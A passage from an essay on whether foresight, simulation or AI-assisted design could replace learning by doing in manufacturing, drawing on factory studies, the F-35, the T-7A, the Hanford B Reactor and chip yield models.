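None of these studies divides a whole experience curve into its causes, but together they give a rough range. In the wartime data, between 40% and 46% of the fall in total costs was associated with a product's own cumulative output. For labour hours, the figure was about two-thirds. What staff learned by making the units must account for less than this, because the figures include the effects of machinery and research that grew with output. Learning from production seems to have contributed very little at the chemicals company, but it was responsible for most of the early gains at Lockheed. A reasonable guess is that it accounts for between a tenth and a third of the fall in a typical manufactured product's total cost, but products vary too much for any single number to be very useful.

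Even the upper figures change the estimated value of a head start. At a learning rate of 20%, the 1,000th unit costs about 11% as much as the first. If cumulative production causes half of each percentage fall, as in the wartime study, it accounts for a learning rate of about 11%. A designer who foresaw everything the first 1,000 units could teach would then start at about 33% of the usual first-unit cost. Reaching 11% of that cost would also require the improvements that other people make while an ordinary factory produces those 1,000 units.

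The same reasoning affects forecasts of very fast growth, such as Davidson and Hadshar's forecast for robots. They took their learning rates from industries in which cumulative production needed years to double, so each doubling came with several years of progress from elsewhere. Suppose an industry doubles its cumulative production every three years and has a learning rate of 20%, half of it due to the passage of time. If the industry began doubling every month, each doubling would bring only a month of outside progress, and the learning rate would drop to about 11%. It would stay at 20% only if progress in the rest of the economy also became 36 times faster. A superintelligence might achieve that, but it would have to speed up the industries that supply the robots' motors, batteries and machine tools as well as the robot factory.

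If foresight means predicting what a firm would have learned from making the first thousand units, there is therefore less for it to replace. But the case is stronger for the broader claim that a product could become cheap without first being made in large numbers. Much of the reduction in costs comes from machinery that a firm could buy earlier or research that it could do earlier. Firms often hold back because they can't be sure of selling enough to recover the money.

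AI would weaken that connection between volume and research. If it cut the cost of the lid project from $50,000 to $5,000, the project would pay for itself after one million lids instead of ten million, and the company could afford it for lids that it doesn't currently try to improve. If the company were confident of future sales, it could do the research before making any lids. AI would save less on research that depends mainly on laboratory trials.

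## Could factory problems have been foreseen?

Cost records can show how much of a saving was associated with a product's own output, but not whether anyone could have foreseen what the staff learned. Judging that requires examining each problem separately to find where the missing information was when the designers needed it. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995) did this in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* for two new machines used in putting electronic components on circuit boards.

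### Two machines and 27 problems

A large computer manufacturer developed both machines for its own factories, to replace manual work. The factory first puts a dot of solder paste, which is about as thick as toothpaste, wherever a component's metal leg will connect to the board. A dot can be as small as a full stop. One of the machines, the solder paste profiler, scans the board with a laser to check the position, amount and shape of every dot. The other, the component placer, is a robot arm with a camera that sets each component down so that every leg rests on its dot. An oven then melts the paste, which hardens into solid joints as the board cools.

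When the study began, factories had been using the profiler for 18 months and the placer for two years. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997), a follow-up on the same problems, describes the interviews. For each machine, the researchers interviewed the engineer responsible for designing and debugging it and the technician who ran it, separately and then together. They checked what people remembered against logbooks and plant records.

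Von Hippel and Tyre counted 27 problems that appeared after installation, were serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Users or designers had known about five of these beforehand but had not yet solved them. The other 22 surprised everyone. Von Hippel and Tyre then used the cause of each surprise to work out what information would have prevented the problem, and where that information was while the designers were at work.

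| Where the information was during the design | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers had it but did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| It existed in the factory but had not reached the designers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| It did not exist yet, and the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| It did not exist yet, and other engineers created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The solder paste problem involved information that the designers already had. They knew that the factory would put paste on each board before the placer went to work, but in their laboratory they used adhesive tape instead, because handling solder would have meant complying with expensive rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways as the arm pressed them down, which tests without paste could not have shown. The dots of paste were mound-shaped and firm enough to push a component aside if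 its legs landed on the slopes instead of the tops.

The information needed to foresee the problem with the yellow circuit boards was in the factory. The placer's camera has to detect metal patterns on the surface of each board. Factory staff had sent the designers some sample boards, which all happened to be green, so the designers assumed that every board was green. Some were light yellow, and the camera sometimes failed to detect the metal against them. The staff knew that the colours varied but didn't know that it mattered, and the designers didn't think to ask.

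Nobody could have warned the profiler's designers about the problem with the solder mask, a plastic film that coats the top of the board, because it arose from a change made some months after the profiler arrived. Engineers working on another part of the process made the film slightly thinner so that flux, a chemical that prepares metal for soldering, would spread more evenly. The profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable. It located the board's surface by reflecting a laser off the film, and more of the light now passed through the film and bounced off metal layers inside the board. The profiler sometimes measured the position of one of those layers instead of the surface.

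### How use exposes a mismatch

Von Hippel and Tyre call the process that revealed all 22 surprises "interference finding". They compare it to the way engineers make a metal face flat. The engineer inks a very flat steel block and rubs the face against it, which leaves ink on any spots that stick out. The engineer then grinds those spots down and tries again. The engineer doesn't need to know in advance where the bumps are. Similarly, putting a new machine into a factory brings together a huge number of features of the machine and the factory, and a breakdown marks a place where they don't fit.

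Engineers can tell from a breakdown that something doesn't fit, but often not what it is. Tyre and von Hippel found that the engineers could understand only two of the 27 problems without going to look. They moved between the laboratory and the factory 61 times, driving two to three hours each time. They made 87% of these visits mainly to observe or experiment with equipment, and the rest to work out ideas with other people.

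In one case, the placer was gradually drifting out of position. After talking to the users by phone, the engineer decided they must be programming it wrongly, which they denied. When the engineer finally visited, he or she immediately saw two loose screws on the camera head. The users had been standing next to the screws, but they were watching the boards and didn't know how the machine was supposed to look. The engineer commented that the problem was "not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data". In another case, an engineer moved between the two sites seven times before tracing a similar drift in the profiler to a worn coupling.

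If engineers struggled to name the cause of a failure when they had a description of it, they would presumably have found it harder to name the cause before anything failed. But the descriptions were very poor. "It's not placing right" could have meant any of hundreds of technical faults. An AI that knew the design and watched the machine through good cameras would have had both the engineer's knowledge and the users' view. It might have noticed the screws before the placer drifted far enough to spoil a board.

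### Why available information is hard to use

In ten of the 22 cases, the designers already had the information they needed to foresee the problem, so it seems odd that they missed it. One reason is that so many things might matter. A circuit board has a shape, size, weight, chemical composition, flexibility and many other properties besides its colour, and the problem came from one particular shade of yellow.

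The solder paste problem involved at least three features: the shape of the dots, their firmness, and where the legs landed. If the machine and the factory together have 700 features that could cause trouble, there are about 57 million possible groups of three. Someone who spent a minute on each group, without a break, would need 108 years to check them all, while an AI that thought 10,000 times faster would need four days.

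Accuracy would matter as well as speed, as in the search for cheaper methods. If the AI wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless groups, it would have about 57,000 false alarms to rule out by further thought or quick tests, such as pressing a component onto a single dot of real paste.

The other reason is that a fact may become relevant only after the designers have made certain choices. The colour of the boards began to matter only when they decided to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only when they picked a camera and lighting that couldn't separate the metal from a yellow background. Engineers often change such choices during a project, so even a thorough list of questions sent to the factory at the start could have left out colour. This is mostly a problem of time and effort, and a designer who could think quickly and easily enough could recheck everything after each change.

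### Substitutes for use

Von Hippel and Tyre describe learning by doing as the default way to find problems, but they think designers can find some before production if they are willing to pay for other methods. With a complete and accurate simulation of the factory, every failure would occur in the laboratory. Airlines train pilots in simulators so realistic that time in them counts as flying time. But a simulation can miss a problem if it leaves out the feature that causes it, as the substitution of tape for solder paste shows.

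Designers can also draw fault trees, diagrams that start with a failure and work backwards through its possible causes. They can hire engineers who have seen similar products fail, or reuse parts that have already proved reliable in factories. They can add safety margins or backup parts so that the design still works when conditions differ from what they expected. A camera that could read boards of any colour would have worked on yellow ones even if nobody had known they existed.

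Designers spend more on these methods when a failure would cost more, which is why the builders of nuclear power plants spend so much. AI would reduce the price of some methods more than others. Drawing a fault tree, for example, takes mostly thought, and an AI could remember every recorded failure of every similar machine. *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance* describes how Toyota shifted to finding problems earlier in development. It recommends recording what went wrong on past projects, and combining fast computer simulations with late prototypes, which usually resemble the real product more closely than simulations do.

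### What a better designer could have done

The ten problems for which the designers already had the information are the best candidates for foresight without testing. A designer with enough time and a good grasp of mechanics could have worked out that a leg landing on the side of a firm mound would slide. Even a designer who couldn't predict the result might have seen that tape and paste behave differently, and tried a little paste. That experiment would have taken less time and effort than installing the machine and waiting for complaints.

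For the five problems where the information was only in the factory, the designers could not have deduced it by thinking harder about the machine. Physics would not have helped them work out, for example, what colours of board a particular factory used. But they could have asked, and the people interviewed thought that the factory could easily have supplied the information. A better designer might have requested one of every kind of board, or put a camera over the existing line for a month. These methods depend on the factory already making circuit boards by other means, so they would not be available to a designer planning the first factory for an entirely new product.

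The seven problems that arose from later changes look impossible to foresee, and von Hippel and Tyre think designers are very unlikely to avoid such problems. They compare a factory with the first supersonic aircraft, whose engineers did not know all the stresses it would meet but knew that the physical conditions of flight would not change during the project. Factory staff do make changes, for their own reasons, and these may make a machine unsuitable within a year.

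This is less of an obstacle than it seems. In one of the seven problems, operators of the placer had to correct component positions much more often than anyone had expected. Typing in new coordinates was tedious, so they used a command they found several layers down in a menu, which shifted a component by a set amount. They then asked for an easier way to reach it. A designer who had watched someone operate a prototype for a few days might have seen the need. The command's place in the menu would hardly have mattered if software had been running the placer.

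The solder mask is a harder case, but a designer could still have limited the damage by stating the thinnest film the profiler could measure in its instructions. If a single AI had managed the whole factory, it could have checked how a thinner film would affect every machine before approving the change. It would not have needed to predict the change years earlier, and couldn't have done so reliably, since an AI that could predict all its future improvements would already know how to make them. Some learning would therefore continue after the factory opened, but new ideas wouldn't have to cause new breakdowns.

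On the most favourable reading, a superior designer could have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises before installation and made most of the others less disruptive. But missing those 15 may have done little harm. Within a month of installation, factory staff flagged most of the mismatches that had existed from the start, while improvements based on users' own ideas came later. Von Hippel and Tyre suggest that this pattern would make learning fast just after a new machine arrives and slower afterwards. If so, foresight would mainly prevent the early problems, many of which a short trial with real boards and paste might also prevent.

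Companies that make only a few units of each product get fewer chances to hold such trials. *Start of Production in Low-Volume Manufacturing Industries*, based on several case studies, identifies the lack of opportunities to test and refine products as a main source of problems when production begins.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The estimate of two-thirds comes from 22 problems with two machines at one company. The designers and the factories belonged to the same firm, so they could share information more easily than a supplier and a customer could. The machines also automated a process that people already understood. None of the three cases described above depended on a scientific fact that nobody knew, as problems with a radically new technology might.

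Von Hippel and Tyre counted only problems that someone had diagnosed. This leaves out any that engineers still couldn't explain, which were probably the hardest to foresee. They also left out faults too minor to repair, though many small faults could add up to a significant cost. And because they started from breakdowns, their counts don't show how many problems the designers had foreseen and prevented. If the designers had prevented 200 problems and were surprised by only 22, they were very good at foresight.

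Hindsight makes the surprises look more predictable than they were. Once someone has explained that legs slide off mounds of paste, it is hard to imagine missing it. Von Hippel and Tyre classified each problem by whether the information existed. That is easier to establish in hindsight than whether a reasonable person would have thought to use the information.

### Software faults that testers missed

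A later study of software, *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017), examined 119 bug reports from users of an office suite, a web content manager and three add-ons for a programming tool. The researchers judged that 36 of the faults had escaped because of poor testing and that the other 83, or 70%, were very hard or impossible to find before release.

Most of the 83 depended on one combination of conditions among a vast number. In OpenOffice, for example, changing a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics made any text inside brackets disappear. Others depended on conditions that nobody had documented, such as a folder whose name ended with a space. Only two resulted from changes in the surrounding software after the developers had finished testing.

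Gazzola and colleagues asked what testers could find by trying things out, so their figure of 70% does not necessarily show that use is indispensable, even though developers can run exactly the same program as their customers. A tester would have to happen to try Verdana, brackets and bold italics together. A programmer who fully understood how the program handled fonts might spot the mistake by reading the code, without trying any combinations. A large number of combinations therefore makes trial and error much harder, but not necessarily foresight. Factories have no complete written code to read, so a designer would first have to build an accurate model of how the process works.

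Gazzola and colleagues also relied on hindsight and on sometimes incomplete bug reports. They studied too few programs to show how common each kind of fault is in software generally, let alone in manufacturing.

### A chemical plant analysed before it opened

An older study avoided much of the hindsight problem because the analysts looked for hazards before the plant started. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) covers a new plant at the Danish company Grindsted Products, designed to separate methanol from another chemical. A small team used drawings and operating instructions to check each vessel for disturbances that could cause trouble. They then asked, for each of the 15 steps in the operating procedure, what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, for too long, on the wrong object, and so on.

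The team found about 200 significant hazards. Checks on the finished plant revealed about 20 more that nobody could have identified from the drawings, so the work on paper had found roughly 90% of the total. That work took about 70 hours of staff time, plus some ten days evaluating problems outside the meetings. About 90% of the hazards on the team's list still looked significant after the company had built the plant, so the team had not simply listed everything imaginable.

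This is good evidence that ordinary engineers can foresee a lot when they search systematically. But Taylor and colleagues were looking mainly for dangers such as leaks and fires, not for everything that might raise costs or spoil a batch. Distillation was also a familiar technology. They counted the hazards just after the plant started, and any that appeared later would lower the 90% figure.

The problems that came up during the final checks and start-up had very different causes, and some were oversights. For example, a single circuit failure could have opened the valve at the bottom of the main vessel and released boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general danger months earlier, but an ambiguous note and a partial fix had left it unsolved. Taylor and colleagues concluded that engineers should analyse every solution again for new problems. Cheap AI would make this repeated checking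 easier.

Other faults were visible only in the finished plant. Some drain taps, for instance, would have sent a jet of hot water against a nearby pipe and splashed the operator. The drawings didn't show such details, but a computer model of the full layout might have revealed the problem. Another valve had been fitted backwards, and several engineers had inspected it without noticing, because it looked correct.

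The team had foreseen that the product could freeze and block the condenser, which cools vapour back into liquid. They dismissed the danger because they expected the cooling water to be warm enough to prevent it, but the water was sometimes colder than they had thought. Measuring the temperature of the water supply could have corrected their estimate.

The hardest problem to predict was a slow scum that formed in the waste left after distillation and kept workers from filling the waste drums in one go. Taylor and colleagues wrote that analysis could hardly have predicted this, and they still found it difficult to explain afterwards. A small laboratory trial distillation might have shown it. The company found it, along with the other start-up problems, during about a week of checks and four days of commissioning.

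## Where laboratory work and simulation have replaced production, and where they failed

Companies routinely run laboratory trials like the one that might have revealed the scum at Grindsted, but the results don't always carry over to the factory. Gary Pisano, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied when they carry over in the drug industry, where science explains some production processes well and others badly.

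### Chemical drugs and biotechnology drugs

A company with a promising drug needs a way to make it in quantity. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) collected data on 23 projects to develop such manufacturing processes. Some were for conventional drugs, which chemists make through a series of reactions, and the others were for biotechnology drugs, large molecules usually produced in living cells. Pisano compared how much each project relied on laboratory experiments with its lead time, the time it took to develop the process.

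Chemical projects that put more emphasis on the laboratory tended to finish sooner, but extra laboratory work didn't seem to save time in biotechnology. Pisano attributes the difference to how much people knew about each technology. Chemists had deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, while people in biotechnology often called process development more an art than a science.

Scaling up a chemical reaction shows why theory matters. When a chemist moves a reaction from a flask 10 cm wide to a tank of the same shape a metre wide, the volume grows 1,000 times but the surface only 100 times, so each litre has a tenth as much wall through which to lose heat. A reaction that stayed cool in the flask may overheat in the tank, but an engineer can calculate this from measurements made in the flask. Living cells are much harder to predict. A big tank mixes slowly, so the cells drift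 between areas with more and less oxygen, and they may grow differently or change the product as a result.

Pisano (1996), in *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology*, concluded that biotechnology needed far more learning in the factory, and that teams gained by moving a process there early.

The 23 projects are split between two technologies, which leaves two small groups, and the companies chose how much laboratory work to do. They may have done more of it on processes they already understood, which would have gone quickly anyway. Lead time also measures only speed, so a biotechnology process that took just as long to develop might still have started with a better yield.

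Biotechnology companies know much more now than they did in the 1990s. Many make one antibody after another with the same type of cell and nearly the same steps, so they can plan a new process from the records of earlier ones. They also use hybrid models, which combine equations from biology and physics with patterns fitted to data. Pharma's Almanac's *Economic Benefits of Digital Process Development* (2024) credits such tools with large savings in development and manufacturing, but it is a trade article adapted from an MBA thesis, so it is weak evidence of their size.

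Modelling hasn't removed the need for trials at larger scale. In November 2025, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published an article calling for a network of pilot plants, which are small versions of a factory. According to the article, because biological processes differ from chemical ones, companies making biological products must run a process at more than laboratory scale to get the data they need to design the full plant. Pisano's contrast therefore seems to hold, though it is probably weaker for familiar products such as antibodies.

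### When it pays to learn first

Even where laboratory work is effective, a company may choose to do little of it. *Modelling the Product-Process R&D Dynamics*, by Stamboulis, Adamides and Malakis, simulates this choice using Pisano's framework. Learning before doing determines the factory's initial productivity, and learning by doing then raises it. But the company loses sales while it waits for the laboratory, so managers often start production as soon as they can and fix the problems that appear.

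For a single product, cutting the laboratory work short may be the better decision. Pisano's case for waiting rests partly on later products, because laboratory staff get better at developing processes with each project. Foresight therefore has something like its own experience curve, measured in projects instead of units. A company that keeps cutting the work short never builds up that skill in its laboratory staff.

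A company can also learn on factory equipment without making anything to sell. Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, describe a calculation of the best way to start up a new factory. Under some conditions, the factory should use all its capacity for experiments at first, then switch entirely to production. A lid maker that followed this plan might learn more from a few hundred lids made under deliberately varied conditions than from 100,000 identical ones.

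### Steel wire

Long experience with a material doesn't guarantee that laboratory results will carry over to the factory. Bekaert, a large maker of steel wire, had a central laboratory, and its factories sometimes used the results. On average, using them slowed the factories' learning. The factories had hundreds of machines and settings, and what happened at one stage strongly affected the others. The small laboratory equipment left most of this out, so a change that worked there could make production worse.

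Bohn and Lapré use the term "fidelity" for how closely the conditions of an experiment match those in which people will use the result. Bekaert got higher fidelity by setting aside one production line in a factory for experiments. That line's productivity rose as its staff completed more improvement projects, each a series of experiments. Staff on three other lines tried to repeat this success, but they struggled to learn from experiments and fell back on ordinary practice.

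Another steel company learned a lot from a much cruder substitute. Its engineers tested new equipment with scale models and water, which they had found flows in about the same way as molten steel. Water differs from steel in most other ways, but the engineers only needed to know how the liquid would flow. At Bekaert, the important effects came from interactions between stages, so nobody could study them properly one stage at a time.

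### The F-35: buying before testing

The F-35 fighter, built by Lockheed Martin, is the most expensive example of trusting models too early. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. In 2009, congressional auditors warned that the Pentagon might buy about 270 aircraft before development tests were finished. At the time, it planned to check only about 17% of the aircraft's required characteristics in flight tests and the rest through laboratory work, simulations and other analysis.

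In 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called this "acquisition malpractice". He said planners had believed their design tools and simulations were good enough that testing would reveal few problems.

One problem it did reveal was in the hook that the naval version uses to catch a cable and stop on an aircraft carrier. In trials on land in 2011, the hook missed the cable on all eight attempts. The wheels press the cable flat as they roll over it, and on this aircraft the hook is only about two metres behind them. At landing speed it arrives roughly 0.03 seconds later, before the cable has sprung back up. The real cable did not move as the engineers had modelled. They reshaped the hook and changed the mechanism that holds it down, and in November 2014 an F-35 caught the cable on its first carrier landing.

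Another problem appeared in a ground test, in which engineers repeatedly bent an airframe of the vertical-landing version in a rig to imitate years of flying. They planned to run the test for 16,000 hours, twice the aircraft's intended life, but after about 1,500 hours inspectors found cracks in a bulkhead, one of the large frames that carry the load. The designers had made the bulkhead from aluminium instead of titanium to save weight.

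These failures are evidence against relying on simulation, but they don't show that Lockheed needed to build hundreds of aircraft to find the faults. Testing one aircraft with a cable was enough to expose the faulty hook, and testing one airframe in a rig exposed the weak bulkhead. Building more aircraft before the tests mostly increased the number that needed repair. By 2013 the Pentagon put the cost of such rework at about $1.7 billion.

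The US Army may be taking a similar risk with a new assault aircraft. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that Army leaders brought production forward by 18 months, although a risk analysis had found that the start of production could slip by as much as 18 months. The manufacturer delivered two virtual prototypes in July 2025, but the first flight isn't due until early 2028. The aircraft has been getting heavier, and officials admit that the faster schedule has limited how much weight they can remove from the first physical prototype.

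### The T-7A: parts that fit and air that doesn't behave

Boeing's T-7A Red Hawk, a jet for training US Air Force pilots, was supposed to show how much better digital design had become. The jet went from firm concept to first flight in 36 months, according to Boeing's article *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production* (Jackson, 2026). Boeing has also reported 80% fewer assembly hours than on traditional programmes, and a 75% improvement in how often engineering work was right the first time.

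Some of the gain in assembly comes from Boeing's use of full-size determinant assembly, in which machines drill the holes in each part at their final size before workers join the parts. Workers can then line up the holes instead of holding the parts in large fixtures and drilling them there. This works only if the computer model of every part is accurate and the machines follow it closely. Geometry is a good subject for foresight because engineers understand it completely and can measure a part to a fraction of a millimetre. However, the 80% figure is Boeing's own and comes from very few aircraft, so it isn't yet clear how much assembly will cost when the company builds them in quantity.

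Boeing was less successful at predicting how the aircraft would fly. Flight tests revealed wing rock, an unwanted rolling from side to side when the nose is high relative to the oncoming air. At such angles the air breaks away from the wing in turbulent eddies, which are much harder to calculate than smooth flow. Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021) describes a flight testing improvements to the aircraft's handling at these angles and its resistance to going out of control. Four years later, *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, a review by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), still listed both among the safety issues Boeing was trying to resolve.

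The original ejection seat and canopy system also did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements, and engineers have been testing a new design on high-speed sleds. The remaining flight tests could lead to more changes in the software and flight controls. DOT&E won't use data from the two prototypes in its final evaluation because they differ too much from the later aircraft. That excludes hundreds of hours of flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The early flights still helped Boeing find faults, but they provided much less evidence about the aircraft it will deliver.

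A more ordinary fault is that the aircraft can't fly in the rain. Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026) reports that some outside panels don't seal properly, so water could get in and damage the equipment. Staff had to tape up the aircraft during climate tests. Rain was a predictable condition for a training jet, and engineers could have tested the panels by pouring water on them.

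The Air Force approved production of the T-7A Red Hawk on 23 April 2026, more than nine years after its first flight and over two years later than planned. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* (2026), the first contract covers only 14 aircraft, and officials will approve each of the first three batches separately so they can consider new test results. Development testing is due to end in late 2027, and Breaking Defense expects the first new pilots to start flying the jet in spring 2028. Boeing has lost $3.2 billion on the programme.

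Some of this had causes other than digital design. Boeing agreed to a fixed price, so it bears most of the cost of delays. It also failed to get data from its suppliers on parts whose failure could kill someone, so the first 82 aircraft will carry what the Air Force classes as a "serious" safety risk. One government official complained that Boeing didn't know what it had built, so it took a very long time to deal with each new problem. The same investigation quotes a person with direct knowledge of the programme who said that the Air Force had "no digital anything" for the T-7. The Air Force official in charge of the programme disagrees, and credits digital tools with speeding up the design and helping to predict results.

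Boeing's schedule was also poorly planned, because it made sense only if the designers had already got everything right. A government review quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) found that it left no time to repeat failed tests.

### The B Reactor: one missing number

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, the first large nuclear reactor, was built to make plutonium for American atomic bombs. Its designers relied heavily on theory because they had little else. The first reactor of any kind had run in Chicago in December 1942 at no more than about 200 watts. The B Reactor started less than two years later with a design power of 250 million watts, over a million times as much.

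Most of the predictions were right, but in late September 1944, a few hours after operators raised the reactor's power to about 9 million watts, the power began to fall. Within a day the nuclear reaction had stopped. It then slowly restarted, and later stopped again.

The timing helped the physicist John Wheeler find the cause. He had earlier considered that a product of splitting uranium might absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The delays fitted a substance that forms gradually as another decays, then decays itself over several hours. Iodine-135 has a half-life of about 6.6 hours and decays into xenon-135, which has a half-life of about 9 hours. Xenon-135 turned out to absorb neutrons far more strongly than anything else then known.

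Smaller reactors had given little warning because the effect depends on how intense the neutrons are. Let φ (phi) be the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. Xenon disappears both by decaying and by absorbing neutrons, and φ₀ is the flux at which the two happen equally fast, roughly 10¹³. After the reactor has run steadily for a few days, the fraction of the maximum possible xenon effect is:

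φ/(φ + φ₀)

At a hundredth of φ₀, xenon has about 1% of its maximum effect on a reactor, which operators could easily miss. At a tenth it has 9%, and at φ₀ it has half. A model that left out xenon could therefore match every measurement at low power and still fail badly at high power.

The physicists had calculated that 1,500 tubes of uranium would be enough for the reactor. Engineers at DuPont, the chemicals company that built it, had annoyed some of them by insisting on 504 more in case something went wrong. Loading uranium into the additional tubes produced enough extra neutrons to overcome the xenon, and the reactor eventually reached full power. Without those tubes, DuPont might have had to rebuild it.

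A designer who took Wheeler's worry seriously could have found the problem in the summer of 1944 without building anything, by asking for a test on a small research reactor near Chicago. That reactor had been running since May, but apparently never at full power for long enough at a stretch to show the effect. After the trouble at Hanford, physicists ran it at full power for about twelve hours and saw the same effect. Nobody could have calculated this in advance, because nuclear theory could not predict how strongly xenon-135 would absorb neutrons.

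Other predictions were correct but incomplete. The physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted that neutrons would knock atoms out of place in the graphite surrounding the uranium. The graphite swelled, and by 1946 it was distorting the B Reactor so much that operators shut it down to keep it in reserve. They had expected damage of this kind, but had to run the reactor to learn how fast it would happen.

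### How much margin a prediction needs

The safety margin a design needs, such as DuPont's spare tubes, depends on how accurate the model is and how many things have to go right. Suppose a designer predicts a part's strength with a typical error equal to 10% of the required strength. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chances of failure are as follows.

| Predicted strength above what is needed | Chance that one part is too weak | Chance that at least one of 100 parts is too weak |
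|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.13% | 13% |
| 40% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

A margin that looks generous for one part is far too small for a product with 100 such parts. If a better model halved the typical error from 10% to 5%, a margin of 20% would be as safe as 40% was before. Better prediction is therefore most valuable in products that have little room for margin. A reactor can have a third more tubes, but every extra kilogram in an aircraft reduces its range or payload. The F-35's designers had used aluminium for the bulkhead because they had little weight to spare.

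The calculation assumes that the designer has the right model and only slightly wrong numbers. The B Reactor's model left out xenon altogether. DuPont's engineers had been careful to include a third more tubes, but they were lucky that these were enough.

Margins are harder to choose when parts strongly affect each other, because errors are no longer independent. The F-35's hook would have been easier to design if it had been further behind the wheels, but its position depended on the shape of the rest of the aircraft. At Bekaert, a change that improved one stage could likewise cause trouble at the next. Designers can foresee most when they have tested the theory under the conditions in which they will use it, the parts don't affect each other much, and there is room for error. Boeing had the first two advantages when joining the T-7A's parts, but it hadn't tested its theory for flying with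 the nose high.

### Where simulators get their accuracy

Much of the accuracy of good simulators comes from past experiments rather than from theory alone. Engineers usually calculate the turbulent flow of air around a wing with simplified equations, because the full ones would take too much computation. One of the most common versions contains five constants, and its developers chose the values to match experiments on simple flows. It works well for similar flows and less well for others, such as the eddies over a wing at a steep angle.

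Reactor simulators also depend on past measurements. A modern one would easily predict the B Reactor's 1944 shutdown because it includes the measured neutron absorption of xenon-135, which the reactor's designers didn't have. Physicists still can't calculate that value accurately from basic physical laws, so the simulator couldn't predict the shutdown without the measurement.

The F-35 programme also needed a simulator for its final evaluation, to recreate dense enemy defences that no test range could reproduce. Engineers first had to check it against data from real flights. The flying part of the evaluation began in 2018, but pilots didn't finish the simulated missions until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, by which time Lockheed had built about 1,000 aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force shipped the T-7A's training simulators even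 though they had passed fewer than 30% of the tests on some key measures. Such a simulator has to imitate an aircraft while engineers are still measuring and changing how it handles.

Accurate models require money as well as data. Production volume affects whether they are worth the expense, as it does for research on a process. GAO found that few American weapons programmes had developed a full digital twin, a virtual copy of a product that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. The Army decided against one for its long-range hypersonic missile system partly because it planned to buy only three batteries.

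Bohn and Lapré describe stages in what people know about a cause. At first they don't know that it exists. Then they become aware of it, learn whether it helps or hurts, measure how large the effect is, explain it with a formula based on scientific theory, and finally learn how it acts together with all the other causes. A simulation can be trusted far outside past experience only if its makers have reached the last two stages for every cause that matters. Wheeler had been at the second stage. He was aware that some product of the reaction might absorb neutrons, but he had no figure for how strongly the one that did would absorb them.

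In a new field, designers are at an early stage of understanding many causes of failure at once. A superintelligence designing the first factory for molecular machines would have no records of how the parts stick, wear or break when millions of them work together. It could learn some of this by testing a few parts, much as the physicists near Chicago learned about xenon by running a small reactor for twelve hours.

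## Chip yields as a test case

Chipmakers are better equipped for foresight than almost any other manufacturer. They have decades of physics research, detailed simulators, and enough money to measure nearly everything, yet their new processes still start with low yields. Bohn and Lapré report that initial yields are sometimes well below 50%, even though a single percentage point can be worth millions of dollars a month. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that up to 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, falling to under 10% as the maker gains experience.

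The number of steps explains much of the difficulty. As in the earlier example of a 1,000-step process, a 99.9% success rate at each step leaves only 37% of the chips working. For 90% of them to work, each step has to succeed 99.99% of the time, which means cutting its failure rate tenfold. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, wrote that many steps were based on "art and know-how rather than science", which made them hard to repeat on different machines or in another factory.

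Factories lose chips in two ways. Line yield is the share of wafers that get through the factory, and die yield is the share of chips on those wafers that work. Leachman (2014), in course notes on manufacturing, attributes line losses to damaged wafers and to errors such as a skipped step or a wrong recipe. An AI that controlled the machines could probably avoid most of these. Die yield is harder to improve, because a wafer can go through every step as planned and still contain hundreds of defective chips.

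### From defect density to yield

Defect density, D, is the average number of chip-killing defects per unit area. A chip of area A therefore has A·D such defects on average. If they fall independently of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that a chip has none:

Y = exp(−A·D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip has a yield of exp(−0.1), or 90%. An 8 cm² chip, about the size of a large AI processor, has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%.

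Real defects often cluster, for example along a scratch. Clustering raises the yield, because many of the defects land on chips that are already dead. Engineers allow for this with the negative binomial formula:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

The smaller α (alpha) is, the more the defects cluster, and when α is very large the formula gives the same answer as the Poisson one. The table uses an α of 2 for clustered defects.

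| Defects per cm² | 1 cm² chip, independent | 1 cm² chip, clustered | 8 cm² chip, independent | 8 cm² chip, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 44% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 45% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 67% | 69% |

A factory with 0.5 defects per square centimetre can already make small chips at a tolerable yield, but its yield of large chips will be very low. Designers can also prepare for defects without knowing where they will occur. They give memory chips spare rows of cells, and companies sell processors with a faulty core switched off. These measures serve the same purpose as DuPont's spare uranium tubes.

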